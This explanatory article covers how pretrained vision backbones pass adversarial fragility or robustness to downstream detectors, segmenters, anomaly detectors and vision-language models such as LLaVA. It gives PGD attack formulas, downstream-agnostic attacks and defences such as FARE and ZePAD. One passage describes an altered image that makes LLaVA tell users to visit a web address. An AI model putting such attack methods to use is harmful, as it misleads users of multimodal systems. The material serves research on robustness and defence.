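# How Pretrained Vision Backbones Pass Robustness, Fragility, Opacity and Biases to Downstream Models

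## What a backbone is and what it can pass on

In computer vision, a backbone is the part of a neural network that turns an image into features, which are arrays of numbers describing what the image contains and roughly where. A task-specific part, the head, turns those features into an answer, such as a class name, boxes around objects, or a label for every pixel. For each new task, developers usually put a new head on a backbone already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Researchers call the new task, such as detection or segmentation, the downstream task.

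Reusing a backbone saves labelled data and computing time. It also puts the same pretrained weights in many otherwise unrelated systems, so a flaw in those weights may reach all of them. The properties they may inherit include vulnerability to deliberate attack, tolerance of noise and blur, biases from the pretraining images, and opacity, the difficulty of explaining why a model produced a given output.

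### From classifier to detector and segmenter

A common backbone is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. As a classifier, it takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Successive stages shrink the image to grids of 56 by 56, 28 by 28, 14 by 14 and 7 by 7 positions, while the number of values at each position grows from 256 to 2,048. The network then averages the last grid into a list of 2,048 values, and a final layer converts that list into 1,000 class scores.

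The backbone is every layer before the final one, which is the classifier. Only the final layer is specific to the thousand ImageNet classes, and it holds about 2 million of the network's roughly 25 million weights. People who reuse the network discard those weights and keep the rest. Gu (2022) describes the same division into a feature extractor and a classifier in a Munich thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models*, and calls the extractor a "backbone" when it is used for downstream tasks.

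A detector needs more modules on top of the backbone. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) divides modern detectors into a backbone, which isn't specific to detection, and detection-specific modules. These modules are the heads and the "necks" that combine feature maps before passing them to the heads. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the backbone, which processes the entire image, from the head, which then processes each candidate region separately.

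This example follows a street photograph of 1,280 by 800 pixels through a detector. The photograph shows parked cars and a pedestrian who fills a box 80 pixels wide and 200 high. The detector is Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage design, with a ResNet-50 backbone and the neck that Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*.

1. The backbone produces four feature maps, with one position for every 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels of the photograph. Their sizes are 320 by 200, 160 by 100, 80 by 50 and 40 by 25. The coarse maps carry more information about what an object is, the fine ones about where it is.
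2. The neck enlarges each coarse map and adds it to the next finer one, so that all four maps carry both sorts of information.
3. A small network slides over every position and proposes regions that may contain an object.
4. The detector picks a map for each region according to the region's size. By Lin and colleagues' rule the level is 4 + log₂(√(width × height)/224), rounded down. For the pedestrian this gives level 3, the map with one position per 8 pixels, on which the pedestrian covers 10 by 25 positions. The detector condenses these into a 7 by 7 grid.
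5. The head passes that grid through two layers of 1,024 units and outputs class scores and a corrected box. After the removal of duplicate boxes, the result is a list with entries such as "person", a confidence and four coordinates.

Lin and colleagues started the head's layers from random values because ResNet has no pretrained layers to use there. Anything the detector inherits from ImageNet therefore comes through the backbone.

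A segmenter can be simpler. Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, replaced the last layer of several classifiers with one that scores every class at every position of the feature map. They then enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the image. The coarsest map of the street photograph has 40 by 25 positions, and the pedestrian is only two and a half positions wide, so the outline is crude. Shelhamer and colleagues sharpened such outlines by adding scores from finer maps. The output assigns each pixel to a class such as road, car or person, but does not separate overlapping pedestrians.

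*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists more recent systems that still use this arrangement, in which the backbone is often called an "image encoder." LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, joins a language model to the pretrained image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts.

### Two ways to reuse a backbone

In fixed-feature transfer, the developer freezes the backbone's weights and trains only the head. If the head is a single linear layer, this is called linear probing. For classification, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes running each image through the pretrained network, taking the outputs of the next-to-last layer, and fitting a linear classifier to them. In full fine-tuning, training on the downstream task starts from the pretrained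 weights and changes the backbone and head together.

Full fine-tuning usually gives better results on ordinary images. When Shelhamer and colleagues trained only the output layer of their segmenter, it reached 73% of the score they got by training the whole network. Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, call fixed-feature transfer uncommon in detection and segmentation, but they study it because a frozen backbone does not change during training, so they can measure what the backbone alone contributes. Full fine-tuning can erase properties the backbone acquired in pretraining. A middle option is to train the whole model with a smaller learning rate for the backbone, as Li and colleagues do with their detector.

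### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model errs. Let x be an image, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The condition on the right means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each red, green or blue value change by at most 8.

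For a deep network nobody can solve this problem exactly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard approximation, takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, moving each value by the step size α in the direction that increases the loss. Π then returns any value that has moved beyond the budget to the nearest allowed value. With a starting value of 120, a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a sign that stays positive moves the value to 122, 124, 126 and finally 128. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step equal to the whole budget.

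Adversarial robustness is always performance under the strongest attack that someone has tried, within a stated budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted the PGD attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. But they tested only MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of very small images, and they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

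A detector's loss adds a term that penalizes wrong classes to one that penalizes misplaced boxes, so an attacker can target either one or both. Li and colleagues attack each term separately and then both together, using 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of the perturbation budget. They compute the gradient through the whole detector, from the head back through the backbone to the pixels.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. With θ for the model's weights, the aim is to

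minimise over θ the average, across training images, of max L(fθ(x + δ), y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice, each round runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts them to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues reported that, against the strongest attacks they tested, their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only have to classify clean images. A backbone is robust if its pretraining included this procedure and standard otherwise.

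Two budgets can be compared only if they measure the size of a change in the same way. The robust backbones in the experiments of Salman and colleagues and of Yamada and Otani were trained with an ℓ₂ budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes, whereas an ℓ∞ budget limits the largest single change. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ₂ budget of 3 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image allows a change of about 2/255 per value. But an attacker may also concentrate the whole budget on a small patch, which an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 would forbid.

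### Corruption and the scores

Corruption robustness is how much of its performance a model keeps when images are unintentionally damaged, for example by noise, blur, snow or compression. The usual test applies 15 synthetic corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital), first assembled for ImageNet classifiers. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues adapted the test for detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), with five severity levels for each corruption. They divide the average score across all corrupted versions by the score on clean images. One minus that ratio is the relative drop, which Yamada and Otani use as a main measure of robustness.

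Suppose detector A scores 40 on clean images and averages 24 on corrupted ones. Its relative drop is 1 − 24/40, or 40%. Detector B scores 30 and 21, a drop of 30%. B keeps a larger share of its performance, but A does better on the corrupted images. Because relative drop alone can make a weak model look better than a stronger one, it should be reported with the clean score. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by average corrupted score and require the clean score and relative drop with each entry.

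The scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that a prediction and the truth share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector places the pedestrian's 80 by 200 box 20 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 12,000 pixels and the total area is 20,000, so the IoU is 0.6. AP50 counts that box as correct because its threshold is 0.5, but a threshold of 0.75 would make it an error. Average precision ranks a detector's boxes by confidence and summarises what fraction are correct as the list grows to include more of the true objects. The stricter AP of COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes, averages the result over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. It can be much lower than AP50. He and colleagues report 55.2 AP50 but only 33.6 AP for the object outlines predicted by a Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid.

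The standard score for segmentation is mean IoU (mIoU). For each class, let n be the number of correctly labelled pixels, t the number that truly belong to the class and p the number that the model assigned to it. The class's IoU is n/(t + p − n), and mIoU is the average over all classes. If 400,000 pixels of the street photograph are road, and the model labels 380,000 pixels as road, 360,000 of them correctly, the IoU for road is 360,000/420,000, or about 0.86. Every class has equal weight in the average, so a low IoU for pedestrians reduces mIoU as much as an equally low IoU for road would, even if pedestrians cover far fewer pixels.

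### The inheritance claim

According to Gu, deep convolutional networks, capsule networks and vision transformers can all serve as backbones for tasks such as detection and segmentation, but all three make decisions that are hard to explain and can be misled by tiny perturbations.

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, so each of its early features depends on a small neighbourhood of pixels. Deeper layers combine these into features that cover larger areas.

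A capsule network represents each part or object by a vector called a capsule. The vector's length represents confidence that the part or object is present, and its elements encode the properties of that part or object. A procedure called routing sets how much each low-level capsule contributes to each higher-level one.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Its attention layers can pass information between any two patches, starting with the first layer.

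Gu ranks the three architectures by inductive bias, their built-in preference for some solutions over others. Capsule networks have the most and vision transformers the least.

Gu traces both weaknesses to one cause: these models recognise objects by different visual features from those that people use. That makes their decisions hard to follow and leaves them open to perturbations that people barely notice. If this is right, the weaknesses lie in the features, which a downstream model takes over. The argument is plausible, but Gu does not demonstrate it. The experiments concern classifiers, and the thesis's explicit remark about downstream tasks is that better classifiers often improve them. Fine-tuning may also change the features. The three architectures also differ in how much they matter as backbones in practice. None of the eight recent models in Gupta and Passerone's overview uses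 a capsule network as its image encoder.

### Three meanings of "transfer"

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different things, and evidence about one of them does not settle the others.

Robustness transfers if a downstream model with a robust backbone withstands attack or corruption better than the same model with a standard backbone. Testing this requires attacking or corrupting the downstream model's own inputs. Li and colleagues attack detectors, and Yamada and Otani test detectors, segmenters and classifiers on corrupted images.

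Accuracy transfer concerns only whether a robust backbone raises the downstream model's accuracy on unmodified images. Salman and colleagues asked this question and saw reasons to expect either answer. Robust classifiers are less accurate on ImageNet, and less accurate classifiers usually make worse backbones, but adversarial training may push a network towards features more like those that people use. A detector could gain two points of AP50 on unmodified images from a robust backbone and still drop to almost zero under PGD. Li and colleagues stress this difference between accuracy and robustness, noting that Salman and colleagues reported no results on whether robust backbones help detectors or segmenters under attack.

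Attack transfer occurs when adversarial examples computed on one model also fool another. The attacker needs no access to the target, only a sufficiently similar substitute. Public backbones make this a practical worry, since the attacker may be able to download the same network the target's developers built on. Gupta and Passerone describe one such case, in which Zhao and colleagues computed adversarial images on CLIP models and used them, with high success, against other large models that handle both images and text. Transferred attacks are still usually weaker than direct ones. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, kept 46% accuracy against attackers with full access and 64% against attacks computed on other networks.

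## Frozen backbones: how fragility and robustness pass through

When a developer freezes the backbone and trains only the head, a change to the pixels can affect the answer only by changing the features. The distance an attacker can move the features therefore limits the damage on any task. For a linear head, a few lines of algebra give the limit.

### The bound for a linear head

Let g(x) be the list of feature values that the backbone computes from image x. A linear head gives each class i the score wᵢ · g(x) + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant, and the model answers with the highest-scoring class. Suppose that class 1 wins on the clean image and class 2 is a rival. The gap between their scores is

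gap(x) = (w₁ − w₂) · g(x) + (b₁ − b₂)

When an attacker adds δ to the image, the constants stay the same, so the gap changes by (w₁ − w₂) · (g(x + δ) − g(x)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths:

|change in gap| ≤ ‖w₁ − w₂‖ × ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖

The first factor depends only on the head, and the second only on the backbone. If their product is smaller than the gap, the prediction cannot change from class 1 to class 2.

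In an invented example, a head separates cars from trucks. The difference between its two weight vectors has length 2, and "car" leads by 6 on one photograph, so the features would have to move by at least 3 to change the answer. With a stable backbone, no attack within the budget moves them by more than 1, so "car" still leads by at least 4. With an unstable backbone, an attack within the budget can move them by 10. This can change the gap by as much as 20, so "truck" could win by 14.

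It will do so only if the features move in exactly the wrong direction. A displacement of 10 changes the answer only if it lies within about 73 degrees of the worst direction, and at right angles to w₁ − w₂ it does not change the gap at all. So a large displacement does not prove fragility, although a small one guarantees robustness. Displacement also has no fixed unit. Multiplying all the features by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten would make the displacement ten times larger without changing any answer.

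### Two theorems and their tightness

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, built two theorems on this argument. They summarise the backbone's contribution in an adversarial sensitivity (AS) score, which is the largest feature displacement that an attack within the budget can cause, averaged over n images:

AS = (1/n) Σ max ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖, where ‖δ‖ < ε

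Their first theorem concerns the loss. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the expected loss under attack exceeds the expected clean loss by no more than

C₁ × L(W) × AS + C₂ × √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

C₁ limits how fast the loss can change as the scores change, L(W) measures the size of the head's weights, and C₂ is the largest value the loss can take. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, C₁ is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest class weight vector. The second term accounts for sampling error and shrinks as n grows. The theorem assumes a linear final layer, a loss with the limits C₁ and C₂, a network that is already fixed, and images drawn independently, but it assumes nothing about how the backbone was trained.

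The second theorem applies the bound above to a single image and every other class at once. For each class j other than the predicted class y, the bound is the score gap between y and j divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The prediction cannot change if the feature displacement is no larger than the smallest of these bounds.

To test the theorems, Nern and colleagues took two adversarially pretrained backbones, one trained on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-100 (very small images in 100 classes). They froze both and trained linear heads for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (tiny grey pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of scenes). "Condition met" in the table is the share of test images that satisfied the second theorem's condition.

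| Pretraining data | Downstream task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Condition met | AS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% | 1.05 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% | 15.7 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% | 53.2 |
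| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% | 2.75 |

The model's prediction stayed the same under attack for every image that met the condition, as the proof requires, but also for many that didn't. In the first row, 13.4% of the images met the condition, while predictions for 42.2% stayed the same. The bound on the loss is looser still. For the same pair of datasets, the bound on the rise was 2 × 4.4 × 0.98, or about 8.6, while the measured rise was 0.74. Across the six pairs, the bound was roughly 12 to 55 times the measured rise. Nern and colleagues also found the displacements by running an attack, which may miss the true maximum, so an image that appears to meet the condition is not quite guaranteed to keep the same prediction.

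The bound is still useful because it implies that the loss should rise less for a head with smaller weights, and it did. A penalty on large weights cut the length of the longest weight vector in the first row from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46.

In the ImageNet rows, one frozen backbone kept nearly all its accuracy on the scene photographs and none on Fashion-MNIST. Its AS score was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 2.75 on the scene photographs and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. Nern and colleagues think the likely cause is the difference between ImageNet photographs and Fashion-MNIST pictures, which were enlarged from 28 pixels wide to 256. Adversarial pretraining had made the features stable around images like those in the training set, but not around every image. A developer can check for this before training a head, since the AS score needs only unlabelled images from the new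 task. A score far above the one on the pretraining data is a warning. But scores from different backbones are not comparable. The CIFAR-100 backbone lost 28 points with a score of 2.11, while the ImageNet backbone lost 6 points with a score of 2.75.

Neither theorem covers nonlinear heads. A detector's head has several layers, and the detector also selects regions and discards duplicate boxes, so a very small change in the features can make a box appear or vanish. Unchanged features still give an unchanged output, but no comparably simple formula describes the effect of a small change. Evidence about frozen detectors therefore has to come from experiments, such as Yamada and Otani's tests on corrupted images, which belong with the discussion of fine-tuning.

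### Why the pretraining method matters

The bound takes the feature displacement as given. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of why adversarial pretraining reduces it. The paper uses a sparse-coding model, in which each image combines only a few hidden features, about k out of d possible ones. The network receives z = Mx + ξ, where x contains the features, M is a fixed rotation that mixes them, and ξ is noise. The network has two layers, and each hidden node adds up some of the features and outputs zero unless the total passes a threshold.

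Clean training on such data has many almost equally good solutions. In some, each node responds to one feature, which Xing and colleagues call purification, while in others each node responds to a mixture of features. The two kinds of network perform about equally well on ordinary images but differently under attack.

Suppose one node responds to both wheels and leaves, and the image shows a wheel but no leaves. The wheel has already switched the node on, so if the attacker adds a trace of leaf too faint to see, the node transmits it. In a purified network, a separate node handles leaves, and the trace is too weak to switch it on. The attacker can therefore exploit only the k active features, and the loss rises in proportion to ε√k. If each node mixes m features, the rise can be of the order of ε√(mk), so with nine features per node it is about three times as large, ignoring constants.

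Xing and colleagues freeze the hidden layer and train a new output layer on clean data for the downstream task. They prove that for some networks with the lowest possible clean pretraining loss, the downstream model's rise is far above ε√k. If a network minimises the adversarial pretraining loss and has fully purified nodes, the rise stays on the order of ε√k. This holds for supervised pretraining and for contrastive pretraining, in which the network learns to tell whether two views come from the same image.

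The first half of the result proves only that some of the best solutions are fragile. It doesn't show how often ordinary training ends in one. The second half assumes that the downstream images combine the same kind of hidden features through the same rotation M. Enlarged pictures of clothes may well break that assumption for an ImageNet backbone. That would fit what Nern and colleagues saw, but the link is a conjecture.

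Xing and colleagues showed that the fragile case occurs in practice. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer, and attacked the resulting model with PGD at 8/255. When they used clean images for both pretraining and training the new layer, the model scored 95.5% on clean images and 0.1% under attack. When they pretrained it adversarially but still trained the new layer on clean images, it scored 84.7% and 42.9%. A network trained adversarially from end to end scored 49.5% under attack, so the frozen backbone provided most of the robustness that full adversarial training did.

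Adversarially training the head did not make up for a fragile backbone. When Xing and colleagues trained the last layer this way on top of clean-pretrained features, accuracy under attack rose only to 10.9%, and clean accuracy fell by almost half, to 47.7%. These figures are for the easiest kind of transfer, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10, but the researchers report a similar pattern after pretraining on CIFAR-100. Robust backbones are attractive in practice because they save users training time. By the figures the researchers cite, training this network on one graphics processor takes an hour with clean images and 20 hours with adversarial ones, and a provider of robust backbones would do the longer training once for all users.

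### One perturbation against many tasks

An attacker who does not know the head cannot compute the gradient of its loss, but anyone who can download the backbone can choose a perturbation δ that makes ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ as large as possible. Every head built on that backbone then receives the displaced features. A particular head's prediction may stay the same if the displacement is orthogonal to the differences between its weight vectors. However, the attacker does not need to fool every head on every image, and can look for one perturbation that displaces the features of most images.

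*Pre-Trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) gave an early demonstration. Its method raises the activations in the backbone's early layers and adds noise during the search so that the perturbation transfers better to fine-tuned models. Early layers are a sensible target if fine-tuning changes them less than later ones, since their edge and texture detectors suit almost any task. The attack succeeded much more often than earlier methods across ten downstream tasks. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) extended the idea to encoders pretrained without labels, using either a faint perturbation or a patch. The attacker in this setting knows neither the pretraining data nor the downstream task. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) tries to produce a specific wrong answer chosen by the attacker, rather than any wrong answer as in the two earlier papers.

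*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other physical agents, describes the vulnerabilities of shared visual encoders as spreading to all downstream systems. This is a fair description of exposure, but how much harm follows depends on the head, the images and any defence.

One defence is to fine-tune the encoder adversarially for each task, as *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) proposed. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, report that this raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% in one setting but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their defence, ZePAD, is designed to avoid this loss of clean accuracy by using three encoders. Two are public encoders with different pretraining methods, which they fine-tune adversarially.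 The third learns only from clean images in the user's own data. Each encoder has its own classification head, and more confident predictions get more weight. A head whose top class has a probability of 0.9 counts about six times as much as one at 0.5.

Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD against the 2023 attack, at a budget of 10/255, using encoders from 11 pretraining methods and six datasets. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, average accuracy under attack without a defence ranged from 13% on house-number digits to 43% on animal photographs. With ZePAD, the averages ranged from 62% to 87%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 65% to 94% on the digits.

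That rise in clean accuracy comes largely from the third encoder, which has learned from the task's own images, and not from robust features. Where the public encoder already suited the task, clean accuracy hardly changed. For example, with encoders both pretrained and used on CIFAR-10, the average rose only from 93.3% to 93.6%.

Much of the protection also comes from having encoders that the attacker did not target. In one ablation on the animal photographs, accuracy under attack was 35.5% with no defence, 59.4% with three encoders and no adversarial fine-tuning, and 74.7% with the full method. In the main tests, the attacker knows how the public encoder was pretrained and on what data, but does not attack the finished three-part model directly. These tests measure resistance to transferred attacks, so their percentages are not comparable with accuracy under a PGD attack with full access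 to the model.

### Replacing the encoder in a vision-language model

Frozen backbones matter most today in models that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which both use CLIP's image encoder. The encoder stays frozen during their training, while the parts that connect it to the language model and, in some systems, the language model itself adapt to its features. Unlike with the classifiers above, anyone who later makes the encoder robust must keep its new features close to the old ones, or the rest of the system will no longer be able to use them.

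CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder, which map images and texts into one space. To classify an image without further training, CLIP compares the image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase at the smallest angle. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two faults in an earlier method, TeCoA, which trained φ adversarially to pick the right ImageNet class name. TeCoA protects only the relation between images and the ImageNet class names, so features relevant to other concepts may drift. It also scores only angles, so the length of each feature vector can change freely, although LLaVA and similar models use the length too.

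Their alternative, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. For each image x it minimises

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ starts as a copy of it. PGD searches for the attacked image z whose features under φ are furthest from φ₀'s features for the clean image, and training updates φ to reduce that distance.

The clean image x is one of the permitted values of z, so when FARE's loss L(x) is small, φ(x) is close to φ₀(x) and the rest of the system receives nearly the same features as before. By the triangle inequality, the distance between φ(z) and φ(x) is also at most 2√L(x). This distance is the feature displacement in the linear-head bound, so by reducing it, FARE limits how much an attacker can change the head's output.

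Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that small changes to the features preserve CLIP's classifications. The cosine similarity between an image and any text changes by at most 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ divided by the length of φ₀(x). If that length were 10 and fine-tuning moved the features by 0.5, no similarity could change by more than 0.1. The fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

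They then put the new encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else, and attacked the complete systems. The table gives averages over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The number after each method is the budget used in its training, in units of 1/255. The averages combine different kinds of score, so they are useful for comparing encoders but are not meaningful as percentages.

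| Image encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA at 2/255 | LLaVA at 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo at 2/255 | OpenFlamingo at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE, 2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| FARE, 4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

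Both systems fail almost completely with the original encoder but keep a substantial part of their performance with the robust encoders. This is good evidence that robustness can pass through a frozen backbone to a large nonlinear model that was never trained on adversarial images. The protection is only partial, since LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder still loses 60% of its clean score at 4/255.

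How much LLaVA's performance drops on clean images depends on the encoder's adversarial training budget. Its average score falls by about 5 points with the weaker FARE encoder and by 11 with the stronger one. The drop is largest on questions that require reading text in an image, where the stronger encoder lowers the score by about a quarter, from 37.1 to 27.6. General question answering drops only from 74.5 to 68.3. Reading small print may depend on fine detail that adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

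Results are better against attacks that try to force a particular output. An altered street photograph makes the original LLaVA tell the user to visit a web address, while LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder still describes a busy street. Only encoders trained at 4/255 resisted these attacks fully. A developer worried about planted messages would therefore have to accept the larger loss on clean images, and attackers could still make the system give poor answers.

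*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) brings text back into the adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP. It aims to keep the textual guidance that FARE gives up, without tying the encoder to a fixed list of class names. In *Mind the Detail*, Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied the FARE objective outside CLIP, to the transformer backbone of a detector for knee scans. They used the robust encoder's clearer gradients to generate alternative reconstructions of a scan and reveal injuries that the first reconstruction had smoothed away. With the detector's original backbone, the procedure found no more injuries than repeated sampling did.

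### Anomaly detection with DINOv2

Some systems place no trained head on the backbone. Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, studied one that looks for defects in factory products. It uses DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta pretrained without labels. The frozen backbone splits an image into 1,024 patches and computes a feature vector for each. The system stores the vectors from images of a few flawless products, then measures the distance from each patch vector in a new image to its nearest stored vector. The image's anomaly score is the average distance for the 1% of patches with the largest distances.

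A bound similar to the linear-head one applies here. If a patch's feature vector moves by some distance, its distance to the nearest stored vector changes by at most that much. Because there are no weights in between, the system depends entirely on the stability of the features.

Attacking the nearest-neighbour detector takes an extra step, because the nearest neighbour can switch abruptly, which makes the gradient unreliable for PGD. Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict the distances and ran PGD through that network, with 20 steps at 8/255. The attack raises the scores of flawless products and lowers those of defective ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective image scores higher than a randomly chosen flawless one, so guessing gives 50%. With four stored images, the detector's AUROC on the MVTec-AD benchmark fell from 97.5% to 25.8%. On two other benchmarks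 it fell from 91.2% to 24.9% and from 78.7% to 32.1%. These values are far below 50% because flawless products usually scored as more defective than broken ones after the attack. DINOv2's broad pretraining did not protect against this.

Khan and Krawczyk's defence leaves the backbone frozen. It shifts the image by a few pixels in several ways, so that the perturbation no longer lines up with the transformer's patches, and takes the median result. A small added network learns from the stored images to move attacked features back towards clean ones. On MVTec-AD, the defence raised AUROC under attack to 76.2%, or 67.1% when the attacker took the defence into account, with no loss on clean images.

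They then compared three sizes of DINOv2 on MVTec-AD, all with the defence switched on. The smallest, with 22 million parameters, was the most robust at 76.2%, compared with 68.0% for the 86-million-parameter version and 69.8% for the 304-million-parameter version. The smallest also located defects best, scoring 64.4% against 51.3% and 46.1%. Khan and Krawczyk suggest that deeper networks amplify small input changes over more layers, but they do not test this. The defence could also explain the difference. The network it adds grows with the length of the feature vectors, so it has about seven times as many weights for the largest backbone as for the smallest, and it must learn them from the same four images.

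## What fine-tuning does to inherited robustness

The bounds for frozen backbones hold because the features do not change after pretraining. Full fine-tuning changes the features, and the downstream loss does not reward the stability that the backbone acquired in pretraining. How much of that stability remains depends largely on how far the features move, which depends on the head's initial weights.

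### How a new head distorts the features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explained the process with a model small enough to analyse. Its backbone is a matrix B that turns an input x into a few features, and its head is a list of weights v, so the output is v · Bx. For a training image with the correct answer y, the loss is (v · Bx − y)², and its gradient with respect to the backbone is

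2 (v · Bx − y) v xᵀ

This is the error multiplied by the head's weights and by the input. Fine-tuning then goes as follows.

1. The developer puts a head with random weights on a good backbone. Its answers are wrong, so the error is large, and so is the gradient that reaches the backbone.
2. Gradient descent changes the head and the backbone at the same time. Because the backbone's gradient contains the head's weights, which are still arbitrary, the features change to suit a bad head.
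3. The factor xᵀ confines the change to directions that occur in the training images. Features for inputs at right angles to all of them do not change.
4. The head settles on weights that fit the altered features. On images unlike the training set, the features have moved less, and the head no longer fits them.

Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. An invented example with two inputs and one feature shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose pretraining has found the ideal feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the correct answer is five times this feature, or 3x₁ + 4x₂. In the downstream training images, x₂ is always 0. If the backbone is frozen, the head must learn the weight 5, since 5 × 0.6 = 3, and the model is then also correct when x₂ is not 0.

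Suppose full fine-tuning starts with a head weight of 0.6. The backbone's weight for x₁ is also 0.6, so the model initially outputs 0.36x₁ instead of 3x₁. Because the two weights start equal, they receive equal updates and grow together until each is about 1.73 and their product is 3. The training error is then zero, but the backbone's weight for x₂ is still 0.8, so the model multiplies x₂ by 1.73 × 0.8, or about 1.4, instead of 4.

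Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for linear networks trained in very small steps. If the test images vary in directions that the training images lack, the fine-tuned model's error on them stays above a lower bound throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. This happens because the head and backbone change together. In the example, the head would have to reach 5 to predict correctly from x₂, but by then the backbone's weight for x₁ would also be 5, and the model would output 25x₁. The bound grows with the head's initial misalignment, |(v₀ · v\*)² − (v\* · v\*)²|, where v₀ is the starting head and v\* the ideal one. It shrinks as the pretrained features get worse, and for poor features it no longer guarantees any error.

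### Probing first, then fine-tuning

If a bad starting head causes the damage, the developer can train the head first. Probe-then-fine-tune trains a linear head on the frozen backbone (linear probing), then fine-tunes the whole model starting from that head. In the example, the head would start at 5, so the error would be zero and the backbone would receive no gradient. Real features are imperfect, so some error remains after probing and fine-tuning still changes the backbone. The proof that this order does no harm applies only to perfect features.

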